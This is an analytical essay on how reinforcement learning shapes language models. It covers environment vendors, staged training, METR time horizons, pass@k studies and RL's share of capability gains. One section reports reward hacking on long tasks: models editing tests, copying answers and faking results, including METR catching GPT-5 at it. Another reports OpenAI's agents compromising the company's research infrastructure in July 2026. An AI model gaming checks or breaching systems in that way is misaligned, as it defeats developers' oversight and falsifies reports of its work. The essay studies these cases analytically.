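Developers buy many of their environments from vendors. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, gives two examples. To improve a model's slide decks, a vendor might build a copy of PowerPoint and hire consultants and designers to write the grading criteria. For programming, vendors buy real companies' code repositories, including bugs and the engineers' fixes. The model gets the code from before a fix and is graded on whether it fixes the bug.

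The main American vendors include Mercor, Surge AI, Turing and AfterQuery. ChinaTalk estimates that American companies sell roughly half a billion dollars' worth of data, including environments, to Chinese AI developers. AfterQuery reportedly earns half of its $100 million in annual revenue from Chinese developers. Reselling an environment costs a vendor almost nothing. American developers may pay four or five times the usual price to be the only buyer. Environments also lose value as models improve, so vendors want to sell them widely and soon.

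Scale AI said that over half of its training work involved RL by February 2026. Kantrowitz reports that the company's environments for a banking website have to include almost every step a customer might take. Scale AI's Chetan Rane sees models diverging as a result, with some developers concentrating on programming and others on business or consumer uses. The choice of environments would matter less if skills learned through RL transferred freely between domains.

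Longer tasks cost more to create even if the software around them stays the same, because someone has to confirm that each task is possible and that its check works. Suppose an expert costs $100 an hour and solves each task once. Confirming a ten-minute task then costs about $17, and confirming a 40-hour task costs $4,000. DeepSeek used 85,000 prompts to train V3.2 to use tools. Confirming that many tasks would cost about $1.4 million at ten minutes each and $340 million at 40 hours each. A large developer could pay that, but it would have to pay again for harder tasks as its models improved.

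Models could build more of the environments themselves, and ChinaTalk expects developers to use GPT-6 Astra for simple ones soon. OpenAI's agents were not yet dependable at this in autumn 2026. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on the Russian site iXBT, puts their success rate at building training and evaluation environments at 29%.

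### Practising on short tasks

If skills from short tasks carried over to long ones, most of these costs would disappear. Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) tested this in *h1* with school maths problems joined into chains. The answer to one problem becomes a number in the next, such as the price of something a character wants to buy, and the model earns a reward only if the final answer is right. Joining problems this way lets the researchers make tasks of any length with no new human work.

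Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, was trained first on single problems, then on chains of two, and so on up to five. For comparison, other copies were trained only on single problems, only on the longest chains, or on a random mixture of lengths.

| Chain length | Before RL | After training in stages |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35.1% | 58.5% |
| 4 | 6.7% | 18.8% |
| 5 | 3.6% | 9.8% |

Training on single problems improved accuracy on single problems but hardly helped with chains, raising accuracy on chains of two only to 39.4%. Training only on the longest chains did not improve accuracy on them, because the model almost never earned a reward. Training on the random mixture did not help either, even with the same amount of compute.

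Single-problem accuracy doesn't explain why the chains were so hard. The untrained model solved 82.8% of single problems, so with independent errors it would have solved 69% of chains of two and 39% of chains of five. It actually solved 35% and 3.6%. Motwani and colleagues attribute the difference to skills that only chains require, such as keeping track of earlier results:

$$s_j = p\,\sigma_j\,s_{j-1}, \qquad s_0 = 1$$

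Here $s_j$ is the chance that everything is still right after step $j$, $p$ is the accuracy on a single problem, and $\sigma_j$ is the chance that the model carries the earlier results forward correctly at that step. The figures imply that the $\sigma$ terms multiply to about 0.51 for chains of two and 0.09 for chains of five.

Each stage prepared the model for the next. Training on chains of up to four raised accuracy on chains of five from 3.6% to 9.2%, and training directly on chains of five then added little. The trained model also did up to about twice as well on harder maths tests, including the AIME, and improved on logic puzzles and tests of long documents. Staged training therefore looks like a real answer to the problem of rare reward, and Motwani and colleagues prove that under their assumptions it needs exponentially fewer samples than training on full-length tasks.

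A chain of five school problems is far shorter than a week of work, and even after training the model failed nine times in ten on chains of that length. Also, few week-long projects can be split into parts that a program can generate and join, as these chains can.

Two studies of programming agents come closer to real work. *KLong* (2026) trained an agent on very long tasks, first by having it imitate segments of long worked attempts and then by running RL with gradually extended time limits. Its abstract reports large gains on very long tasks and some transfer to other programming tasks. *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026) used ordinary GRPO on 8,000 programming tasks as a baseline, which struggled or got worse on unfamiliar tests with long inputs. The paper's method replaced 1,000 of those tasks with pairs of contrasting attempts and did better on all five tests. Researchers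 have an incentive to pick a baseline that their method beats, but the weak transfer fits what Motwani and colleagues found for training on single problems.

Patel finds a hint of the same problem in his interview with Amodei, who said that a model trained on short contexts may perform worse when used on long ones. Patel admits he may be reading too much into this. The remark concerns how much text a model handles at once, which could cause trouble for reasons unrelated to planning. On present evidence, developers can extend RL to longer tasks by increasing task length gradually, but they still have to supply tasks at each length.

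### What time horizons measure

The best-known measure of progress on long tasks comes from METR. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to a model. It then fits a curve of the model's success rate against human time to estimate the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists these lengths as about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

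Time horizons rose eightfold from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, before developers used outcome-based RL at any scale, so growth in time horizons is not by itself evidence of RL. Growth did speed up later. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, estimates growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. The post predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a large part of compute spending.

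There was little sign of a slowdown by November 2026. In METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) use longer and more open-ended tasks and warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra has a time horizon of about a working week and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months, again tenfold a year. These figures are third-hand, and METR changed its tasks between the two measurements. If they hold up, they are evidence against a sharp slowdown in 2026, but better base models could have kept the trend going while the returns from RL fell.

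The estimates for the strongest models are also very uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 to 66 hours. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) explains that METR's suite had few very long tasks and that researchers had often guessed how long those tasks would take people. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original measurements mostly took people eight hours or less, and models had nearly exhausted even the enlarged suite.

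The tasks in the suite also differ from a week of real work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* likens its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours without knowing the project. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of differences from real work: a program scores every task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely tight, and mistakes seldom carry a heavy penalty. Most of these features also make a task convenient for RL, so a benchmark made of such tasks will probably show RL at its best. METR's update fits this, because models did worse where the work called for judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff scored new evaluations designed by models and found none of them useful.

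### OpenAI's count of its own tasks

The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's agents succeed at jobs its researchers actually give them. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. These figures avoid METR's main weakness, since nobody designed the tasks to be easy to score.

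According to iXBT, OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. If they learned to keep the tasks that models would probably fail, the success rate would rise without any change in the model. Suppose agents succeed at 60% of routine tasks and 10% of unusual ones. Changing the mix from 26% routine to 72% routine takes the overall rate from 23% to 46%. OpenAI also uses an automatic classifier to judge success, and the September edition of its *Research acceleration* (2026) left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. In the six months before that edition, more than half of the successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

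Ramez Naam, a technology writer, uses these data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do. He calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on internal tasks that take about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upward for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Extrapolations from METR's chart give a task length 33 times as long for OpenAI. Part of that gap may come from how task length is measured. An expert who knows a project can be up to ten times as fast as the people METR times, so if OpenAI's estimates assume such an expert, the gap could shrink to about threefold. Naam knows about this possible tenfold difference and still considers the discrepancy large.

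OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs, 35% of jobs launching them, and 25% of jobs writing code for the systems that serve models. The low rate on code fits poorly with the view that RL makes progress wherever a program can check the results, because such code can be run and tested.

Neither METR's nor OpenAI's figures isolate the effect of RL. Between March and October 2026, OpenAI's base models improved sharply on log-perplexity, its researchers used agents far more, and the company presumably improved the software around the models. Isolating the effect would require testing one base model with different amounts of RL on the same long tasks. Comparing successive releases built on the same base model would be a rough substitute. ChinaTalk says that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 are such a pair, but their log-perplexity figures seem too far apart for them to share a base.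 Without better disclosure, outsiders can't be sure which releases do.

### Cheating on long tasks

On long tasks, reward hacking can mean editing the tests, copying an answer the model has found, or faking a result. METR caught GPT-5 doing similar things in evaluation, and METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions many cases detected by an automatic review of the model's reasoning. This shows that a strong model would try to cheat, but doesn't prove that training had rewarded cheating.

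The problem gets worse as honest success gets rarer. If the earlier model, which finishes a week-long task in 0.004% of attempts, found a way to fool the checker in 0.1% of attempts, cheats would outnumber honest successes by 25 to 1, and nearly all of the reward would reinforce cheating. On a ten-minute task that the model solves half the time, the same 0.1% rate would produce only one cheat for every 500 honest successes. An agent working for a week also has far more chances to find a flaw in the checker.

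ChinaTalk describes early versions of vendors' environments that had bugs in the copied software or grading criteria that rewarded the wrong behaviour. Training in stages, on progressively longer tasks, also helps with these flaws because the model can often succeed at each length without exploiting them.

Developers can also monitor the rollouts. Irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи* reports OpenAI's estimate that monitoring can take about 20% as much compute as the work it checks. If both share the same chips, the developer gets about 17% fewer rollouts, which is a small reduction compared with the thousandfold difference in the worked example.

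### The summer 2026 pause

In July 2026, safety problems stopped part of OpenAI's RL training. On 20 July, the company discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, in an incident that also involved the AI model host Hugging Face. It shut down the service that ran the training environments, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. RL compute fell sharply while teams adapted, and OpenAI paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In August, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reported that the company's largest planned training run was still on hold.

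On 7 August OpenAI found early evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities and imposed a second restriction, requiring work on it to move to more secure environments. Over the following week, the number of GPUs assigned to RL on Astra-class models fell by another 59.2%, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the loss. These percentages imply that the Astra-class share of the RL compute OpenAI analysed fell from roughly a quarter to roughly a tenth, while the total fell by only about 2%.

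Such a pause therefore holds back the strongest model more than it reduces RL spending. Two weeks is also short compared with the months a developer needs to build a new generation of models. A lasting restriction on what agents may access during training could matter more, especially for long tasks. Irtafax reports that OpenAI isolates its riskiest workloads from the internet. Agents in those workloads can still practise on copied software projects for as long as the developer likes, but not on live websites or with real customers, where Patel thinks models must learn many of the remaining skills.

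## Whether reinforcement learning creates abilities and plans or draws out those learned from text

When an RL-trained agent finishes a project that its base model failed, RL may have taught it something new or made it reliable at something the base model could occasionally do. Testing each model once per task can't distinguish these cases. If RL only elicits abilities, as OpenAI's Pachocki argues, more of it on the same base model will eventually stop helping. If RL can create them, the limit depends more on tasks and compute.

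Researchers usually test whether reinforcement learning (RL) creates abilities by giving the base model and its RL-trained version many attempts at each problem and seeing whether the base model catches up. It usually does, with some exceptions on unfamiliar tasks. Whether RL creates plans is less clear, because reward can make a model follow a plan that people invented.

### Two success curves that cross

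The measure is called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts:

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left[1-(1-p_j)^k\right]$$

$M$ is the number of problems and $p_j$ is the chance that a single attempt solves problem $j$. If RL only makes existing solutions more frequent, the base model should catch up with the RL-trained model as the number of attempts per problem, $k$, grows.

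On a hypothetical test of ten problems, the base model has a 5% chance per attempt of solving each of eight problems and no chance of solving the other two. After RL, it has a 60% chance on each of six problems and no chance on the other four, including two that the base model sometimes solved.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 36% |
| 8 | 27% | 60% |
| 28 | 61% | 60% |
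| 128 | 80% | 60% |

The curves cross at about 27 attempts. With one attempt, the RL-trained model does nine times as well as the base model, but with 128, the base model solves two more problems. The RL-trained model is better for a user who wants one answer, because the base model's wider coverage only helps someone who can check 128 answers to find the right one. If RL had given the model a 60% chance of solving each of the ten problems, the base model would have levelled off at 80% and never caught up.

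In practice, a base model's chance of solving a problem is never exactly zero. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a language model gives every possible text some probability, so asking whether it can solve a problem only makes sense for a finite amount of compute. A problem that the base model solves once in 10,000 attempts will look unsolvable in 128 attempts nearly 99% of the time. Whether RL "created" the ability to solve it therefore depends partly on how many attempts researchers can run.

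### Where the base model catches up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran this test on open models with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The RL-trained models led at first, one of them by nearly 30 points, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the share of problems solved within 128 attempts was about 9 points higher for a 32-billion-parameter base model than for its RL-trained version.

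As one RL run progressed, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% with one attempt per problem, while the share that the model could solve in 256 attempts fell. Increasing the randomness of the RL-trained model's output to match the variety of the base model's did not restore that share.

Lucky guesses could explain part of this. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest school maths problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25. Their check on the AIME covered only a handful of problems. The programming results are more convincing, because the base models also caught up there and a guess almost never passes a full set of tests. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly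 Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes a measure that scores the reasoning as well as the answer, and argues that RL does favour correct reasoning.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues measured the same pattern on newer models in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026). They trained Qwen3 base models with GRPO and tested them on 120 AIME problems, sampling 512 answers per problem from each model.

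| Attempts per problem | 4B base | 4B after RL | 8B base | 8B after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.8% | 28.3% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 38.6% | 50.1% |
| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% | 58.1% | 60.6% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 68.3% | 66.8% |

The differences at 256 attempts are too small to show that either model does better. Guessing may also have helped the base models, since their scores rose by nine or ten points between 128 and 256 attempts.

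Factual recall is a useful comparison because RL with a pass-or-fail reward isn't expected to teach a model new facts. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that RL-trained models clearly led on general-knowledge questions up to 64 attempts, and that the gap narrowed as attempts approached 256. RL had made it easier to retrieve facts that the model rarely produced. The maths results are similar, so elicitation is a plausible explanation for them too.

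*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a development team that cancelled a longer RL run because of this test. Given 64 attempts at each of 30 problems, the base model solved 20 and the RL-trained model solved 19. The RL-trained model solved none of the ten that the base model had missed. The sample was small, and the team tested only its own standard recipe.

### Longer runs and unfamiliar tasks

Liu and colleagues argued in 2025 that the usual runs were too short. Their recipe, ProRL, trains for many more steps on a wide range of tasks and periodically resets the reference model that keeps training from drifting too far. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) cites ProRL as evidence that RL can expand what a model solves where the base model does poorly, in this case on puzzles made of letters laid out in two dimensions.

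In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) tested ProRL v2, a later version, along with 19 other released RL models of 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Each RL model and its starting model attempted each physics or maths problem eight times. Yang divided each RL model's gain into the parts that came from finishing before the length limit, being right more often, and solving problems that the starting model had finished and got wrong all eight times. The last part, called reach, was at most 2.1 points on any of the four tests, after subtracting the same figure for the starting model. A model can miss a problem eight times and still be able to solve it, so chance should produce many apparent discoveries. Of the 144 physics problems that only an RL model had solved, 3.5% held up when Yang sampled more answers and read the solutions.

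ProRL v2 improved on physics by finishing more of its answers within the limit. Its reach rises to 6.7 points when also counting problems that the starting model never solved but on which that model hit the limit at least once. It is therefore still unclear whether longer training runs help, but across the 20 models, the number of training steps barely correlated with a stricter version of reach (rank correlation of 0.13).

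The best evidence that RL can create an ability comes from Sun and colleagues, who rewrote Manufactoria, an old computer game about building factories that sort robots by their coloured tape, as a new programming language. Qwen3-4B failed all 12,800 attempts at one family of puzzles, 128 at each of 100 test problems, so its average success rate on them was probably below 1 in 4,000.

The model learned nothing from ordinary pass-or-fail RL because none of its attempts succeeded. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test a program passed. This raised the partial scores, but the share of fully correct programs stayed close to zero. After about 100 steps, they switched back to pass-or-fail rewards. The model solved under 1% of the problems for another 450 steps, and then its success rate jumped to nearly 100%.

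The base model could not have caught up with any practical number of attempts, so this gain is hard to describe as elicitation. But the 742 training problems and the 100 test problems came from the same family, so the model may have learned a single procedure and reused it. In separate experiments with programs that simulate bouncing balls, Sun and colleagues found that what the model learned through RL carried over to harder versions and to some new combinations of skills, but mostly not to problems that needed a different kind of solution.

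Some results that seem to contradict Yue and colleagues come from tests with few attempts. *KARL* (2026) reports that after RL an agent scored higher with two attempts than its base model, GLM 4.5 Air, did with 16. In the maths tests by Zhang and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter model after RL also scored higher with 4 attempts (42.6%) than its base model did with 16 (38.6%), but the base model caught up by 256 attempts. KARL's result may hold with more attempts, but a test that stops at 16 can't show whether it does. *PRISM* (2026) tracks programming problems that an 8-billion-parameter model had failed in all 16 attempts and began to solve during RL. But a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would fail all 16 attempts 85% of the time, and this model was also training on these problems.

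*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* tests a different training objective, MaxRL, on Qwen3-4B. After 1,000 steps, the MaxRL model solved every problem that its base model and a GRPO-trained model solved, plus three more. The base model gave these successful solutions a much lower probability than its own wrong answers. By contrast, Yue and colleagues had found that answers from ordinary RL were among those the base model was most likely to write, although they checked only two problems. Both results rest on few problems, but they suggest that how far a model moves from its base depends on the training method.

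The effect of RL also depends on the training that came before it. According to *RL Excursions During Pre-Training*, RL on a checkpoint straight from pretraining raised accuracy on school maths, whether the model had one attempt or 32. On a copy that had first gone through supervised fine-tuning, RL mainly increased how often the model produced solutions it could already find. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, calls the debate unresolved and suggests that RL sharpens skills the base model already has but may produce new behaviour near the limit of its abilities.

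### Three routes from reward to plans

A plan is the sequence of steps a model sets out to follow. A model can have every ability a task needs and still fail because it takes the steps in a poor order or never tries the best approach. RL could change a model's plans by choosing among those the base model already generates, by making rare ones more likely, or by building sequences that human text doesn't contain.

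The first two can happen in the same run. Say that in each round, the training program keeps the successful rollouts and trains the model to use each plan as often as it appears among them. If the success rate of each plan stays constant, the share of rollouts using plan $i$ after $n$ rounds is:

$$p_i^{(n)} = \frac{p_i\,s_i^{\,n}}{\sum_j p_j\,s_j^{\,n}}$$

Here $p_i$ is the plan's share before RL and $s_i$ is its success rate. The table applies this to a model that has to repair a large program.

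| Plan | Success rate | Share before RL | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start editing at once | 10% | 70% | 36% | 3% | 0% |
| Write tests first | 40% | 29% | 59% | 70% | 1% |
| Build a small copy of the program first | 90% | 1% | 5% | 27% | 99% |

After three rounds, the model mostly writes tests first, a plan it already used often. By round ten it almost always builds a small copy, which it did only once in a hundred attempts at first, and its success rate has risen from about 20% to 90%. A plan that the model never proposes stays at a share of zero, however long training lasts.

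#### Choosing among familiar plans

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) studied how a model chooses between plans in a controlled experiment. They invented an arithmetic in which symbols stand for numbers in a scrambled order, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve chains of operations by working forwards from the start or backwards from the result. Working forwards suits problems that ask for the result, while working backwards suits those that ask for an unknown starting number. A model trained on both methods picked one at random and got about 80% of short problems right.

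RL on longer problems raised the accuracy of a model that had seen both methods, working forwards and working backwards, to at least 95%, mainly because it learned to match the method to the problem. Models that had seen only one method levelled off at about 60% for forwards and 50% for backwards. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new method appear in any run. But their training penalised the model for moving far from its starting point, which makes invention less likely, and they used only one small model and one artificial task.

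#### Strengthening rare ones

A model can also learn when to use a step it already knows. Zhang and colleagues had the 4-billion-parameter base model write answers, but inserted the RL-trained model's preferred next token wherever the two models' preferences differed, which was at about 4% of all tokens. Accuracy on one attempt rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, an increase equal to 90.5% of the gain from RL.

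The RL-trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 for the base model. But when the researchers forced the base model to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places, such as after a formula, its accuracy fell to 4.5%. The useful part was choosing when to stop and check. The 4% figure is a poor measure of how much of the plan came from RL, because one inserted word can redirect everything the base model writes after it.

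Yang compared the two models' solutions to physics problems that the starting model solved in one to four of eight attempts and the RL model solved more often. Readers identified 26 steps that made the difference between a right and a wrong answer, and found all of them in the starting model's own attempts. In 17 cases, the starting model's wrong solutions contained the step but failed to carry it through. The RL model's gains on these problems came from more reliable use of steps the starting model could already produce.

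When RL strengthens some plans, it weakens others. In the worked example, the plan of editing immediately disappears, even though it may be the best one for a one-line repair. The mixed model that Zhang and colleagues built solved 67.5% of the AIME problems in 256 attempts, six percentage points more than the RL-trained model alone. The base model's more varied attempts seem to have included some solutions that RL had made rare.

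#### Building new sequences

A model can learn a new plan made up of steps it already knows. If a plan has five familiar steps in an unfamiliar order, and the base model has a 10% chance of taking the right step each time, it will complete the plan on average once in 100,000 attempts. If the reward comes only at the end, a model that makes 16 attempts will almost never succeed. If the checker also rewards each correct step, about one attempt in ten earns a reward for the first step, so the model can learn that step, then the second, and so on. The partial credit for Manufactoria probably worked in a similar way. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) reports the same obstacle on graph puzzles that the model never solved at the start, where several RL methods stalled until the training mixture changed.

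Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a game in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. They represented each solution as a tree whose branches are smaller calculations. After RL, models solved problems with more numbers than they had trained on, using tree shapes that had not appeared in training. Yuan, Chen and colleagues, in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, also conclude that models acquire new skills in RL by composing old ones.

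Models that learn skills separately through RL do not always learn to combine them. In the maths tests of *OMEGA* (2025), models learned separate skills through RL but mostly failed problems that required combining them, and their scores stayed near zero on problems that called for a new strategy. A finding in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) may explain why: training on whole multi-step tasks also improved the separate skills, but training on separate skills was not enough for the whole tasks. RL should therefore build new sequences more often when developers train on complete tasks, which are also the slowest to practise and the most expensive to check.

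None of these experiments searched a pretraining corpus to confirm that a plan was absent from human text. Manufactoria comes closest to showing this because its language was new, but the model may still have adapted a method for writing ordinary programs.

### Why the share of compute is not the share of planning

Because of the three routes, RL's share of compute is a poor guide to where a model's plans came from. A small amount of RL can change which plan a model uses most. In the worked example, singling out a plan that the model used 1% of the time takes about 6.6 bits of information (log₂ 100). By Ord's limit of one bit per rollout, seven rollouts could in principle supply that, although real training needs far more. Krishnamurthy and colleagues used only 1,024 training problems to change how their model planned. Zhang and colleagues recovered 35% of RL's gain on the AIME without further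 training of the base model, by making it begin every answer with "Alright", as the RL-trained model did.

Imitation can also pass on plans that a model first found by trial. Yue and colleagues compared a 7-billion-parameter maths model trained with RL to one trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions. The imitation-trained model solved more problems than the base model at every number of attempts, whereas the RL-trained model fell behind the base model as attempts increased. Imitation had added abilities that the small model's own RL had not. Some of these may have come from DeepSeek's much larger base model, so the test doesn't show how much R1's RL contributed.

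Epoch AI noted that the version of Grok 3 without reasoning did well on the 2025 AIME, which suggested that xAI had trained it on the output of reasoning models, as Microsoft did with Phi-4-reasoning. Suppose one company uses half its training compute for RL, and this leads to a better way to organise long programming projects. Its agents' work ends up in public code, and a second company pretrains a model on that code. The second company's model then plans in a way that the first company's RL selected, even though the second company's own RL share is zero.

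This also complicates the many-attempts test. Yang started from models that were already reasoning models, most of which had learned to reason by imitating others. The test therefore measured what further RL added and missed any plans that earlier RL had supplied. Even a base model may have learned such plans if its training text includes output from reasoning models. That could be why "Alright" helped Qwen3's base model so much, since many reasoning models open their answers with that word.

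A large RL budget, however, may do little except make a model choose more reliably among plans it learned by imitation. In the worked example, the model uses its best plan 99% of the time after ten rounds. Ten more rounds would double the compute but hardly change how it plans. RL would then account for nearly all of the model's preference for that plan, but the plan itself would have come from imitation. This matches Yue and colleagues' finding that longer training raised accuracy but narrowed the range of problems the model could solve.

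When reinforcement learning (RL) selects or strengthens a plan the model learned from human text, the result reflects both imitation and feedback on outcomes. The steps of a plan come from trial and error only if RL built the plan.

### What the forecasts imply about planning

The forecasts suggest different main sources of new plans, so they also suggest different results if researchers ran the many-attempts test on unfamiliar tasks with many steps.

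| Forecast | Main source of new plans | Expected result of the test |
|---|---|---|
| RL will supply most gains | Trial and error, which builds more sequences as tasks become longer and more varied | The base model stays behind, and more RL widens the gap |
| RL's cheap gains are nearly spent | RL has already done most of its choosing and strengthening, and new plans become costly | Ten times more RL barely changes the gap |
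| Pretraining remains the source of new ability | Better base models | The base model catches up, and the next base model proposes plans that the last RL-trained model lacked |

These predictions follow from the forecasts, but the forecasts' proponents have mostly not stated them in this form. Silver and Sutton come closest, since they expect agents to find strategies that people have not. Amodei's version of the optimistic case doesn't require new strategies, because RL could supply most future gains by making models dependable over long tasks, even if they still followed plans that a human engineer would recognise.

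Ord accepts that RL can find solutions beyond its training data. His forecast covers the cost of further gains and does not address how much RL has already changed how models plan. Even if RL stopped producing further gains in 2027, developers would still apply it to each new base model, and reward would still determine which plans those models used most.

Pachocki's claim is about pretraining, and pretraining data can include text written by models as well as by people. If a growing share of that data comes from RL-trained models, a base model could propose a plan that no person ever wrote down. Pachocki would then be right that pretraining supplied the plan, even though another model first found it through RL.

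To test the competing forecasts, a developer could give one base model several different amounts of RL, then test every version on tasks with unfamiliar rules. Researchers would have to classify the plans as well as measure accuracy, as Krishnamurthy and colleagues did when they distinguished working forwards from working backwards. Making 256 attempts at a task that takes an agent a week would use nearly five years of agent time. Researchers could use less by having the base model write only an outline, hundreds of times, and looking for the RL-trained model's plan among the outlines. This would miss plans that form only as the agent meets obstacles.

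A second experiment would vary the pretraining text. A developer could pretrain two models of the same size, one on text from before the first reasoning models appeared in late 2024 and the other on text that includes their output, and compare the plans each proposes before any RL. If only the second model proposed a plan that RL-trained models use, it probably learned the plan by imitating their output. It could also have learned the plan from newer human writing, so the developer would need a third model trained on recent text with the reasoning models' output removed. Outsiders can't run this experiment at commercial scale, and even a developer would have difficulty separating human writing from model output in recent text.

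## Reinforcement learning's share of past gains, and projections to 2029

No developer has published an experiment that separates what RL and pretraining each contributed to one of its leading models. Estimates of RL's share therefore come from comparing released models, which usually differ in several ways. RL's projected share of gains to 2029 also depends heavily on how much capability forecasters assume a tenfold increase in RL or pretraining compute will add.

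### What reasoning training was worth at first

In a 2025 newsletter, Epoch AI asked how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI probably built from it. For each test, Epoch AI fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's models against their pretraining compute. It found the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score and divided that by GPT-4o's compute:

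$$\text{CEG} = \frac{f^{-1}(S_{\text{reasoning}})}{C_{\text{base}}}$$

The compute-equivalent gain is how many times more training compute a base model would have needed to match the reasoning model built from it, as estimated from a fitted curve. On GPQA Diamond, o1's gain was about 9. Across three tests and several pairs of models, including Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, the estimates ran from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. Epoch AI thinks the reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute than their base models, so developers got roughly the benefit of a tenfold larger pretraining run from a small increase in compute.

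RL accounts for only part of this gain, because reasoning models also write longer answers. Epoch AI's roughly even split between training and longer reasoning would leave a factor of about three for each, and Ord's correction for answer length reduces the training part further. Improvements in pretraining methods cause an error in the other direction. Newer models reach a given score with less compute than older ones would have needed, so the fitted curve rises too steeply and understates the compute needed for a higher score. Epoch AI also had to guess some of the pairs of base and reasoning models, since OpenAI may have built o3 from GPT-4.1.

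The gain varied widely between tests. Of the benchmarks on which Epoch AI could compare reasoning models with their counterparts, about 10% showed essentially no improvement, and most of the others improved by more than five percentage points. The weak cases included guessing where a photograph was taken and writing fiction. Epoch AI suspects that RL helps less where answers are hard to check, and notes that most benchmarks consist of questions with definite, checkable answers. An average over benchmarks therefore probably overstates what RL did for ordinary work. Naam's comparison of benchmarks with tasks inside OpenAI and Google gives a similar reason for caution.

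### Gains with and without better pretraining

On Epoch AI's public Capabilities Index, the best score rose from about 142 for o1 in December 2024 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 14 points a year. Figures that Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published in December 2026 allow a similar rise to be divided according to how pretraining loss was changing at the time. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on his article, lists the values on Anthropic's in-house version of the index, which gives somewhat higher scores than the public one for recent models.

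| Developer | Models | Total gain on the index | Gain at nearly constant loss | Gain while loss fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra | 49.4 | 22.0 (GPT-4o to o3) | 27.4 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Fable 5.2 | 49.4 | 10.5 (3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet) | 38.9 |

The two totals are equal by coincidence. At OpenAI, 45% of the gain came with hardly any improvement in pretraining loss, compared with 21% at Anthropic. These percentages are minimums for the share of the gain that came from everything other than pretraining, because developers also scaled up RL while loss was falling.

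The gain from the later period is much harder to divide. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o with a log-perplexity 0.028 lower. If every reduction of that size added 10 points, the fall from 0.902 for o3 to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra would have added 50 points, nearly twice the actual gain, and RL's share would be negative. Either the number of points gained per unit of loss isn't constant, or something besides lower loss produced part of GPT-4.5's lead.

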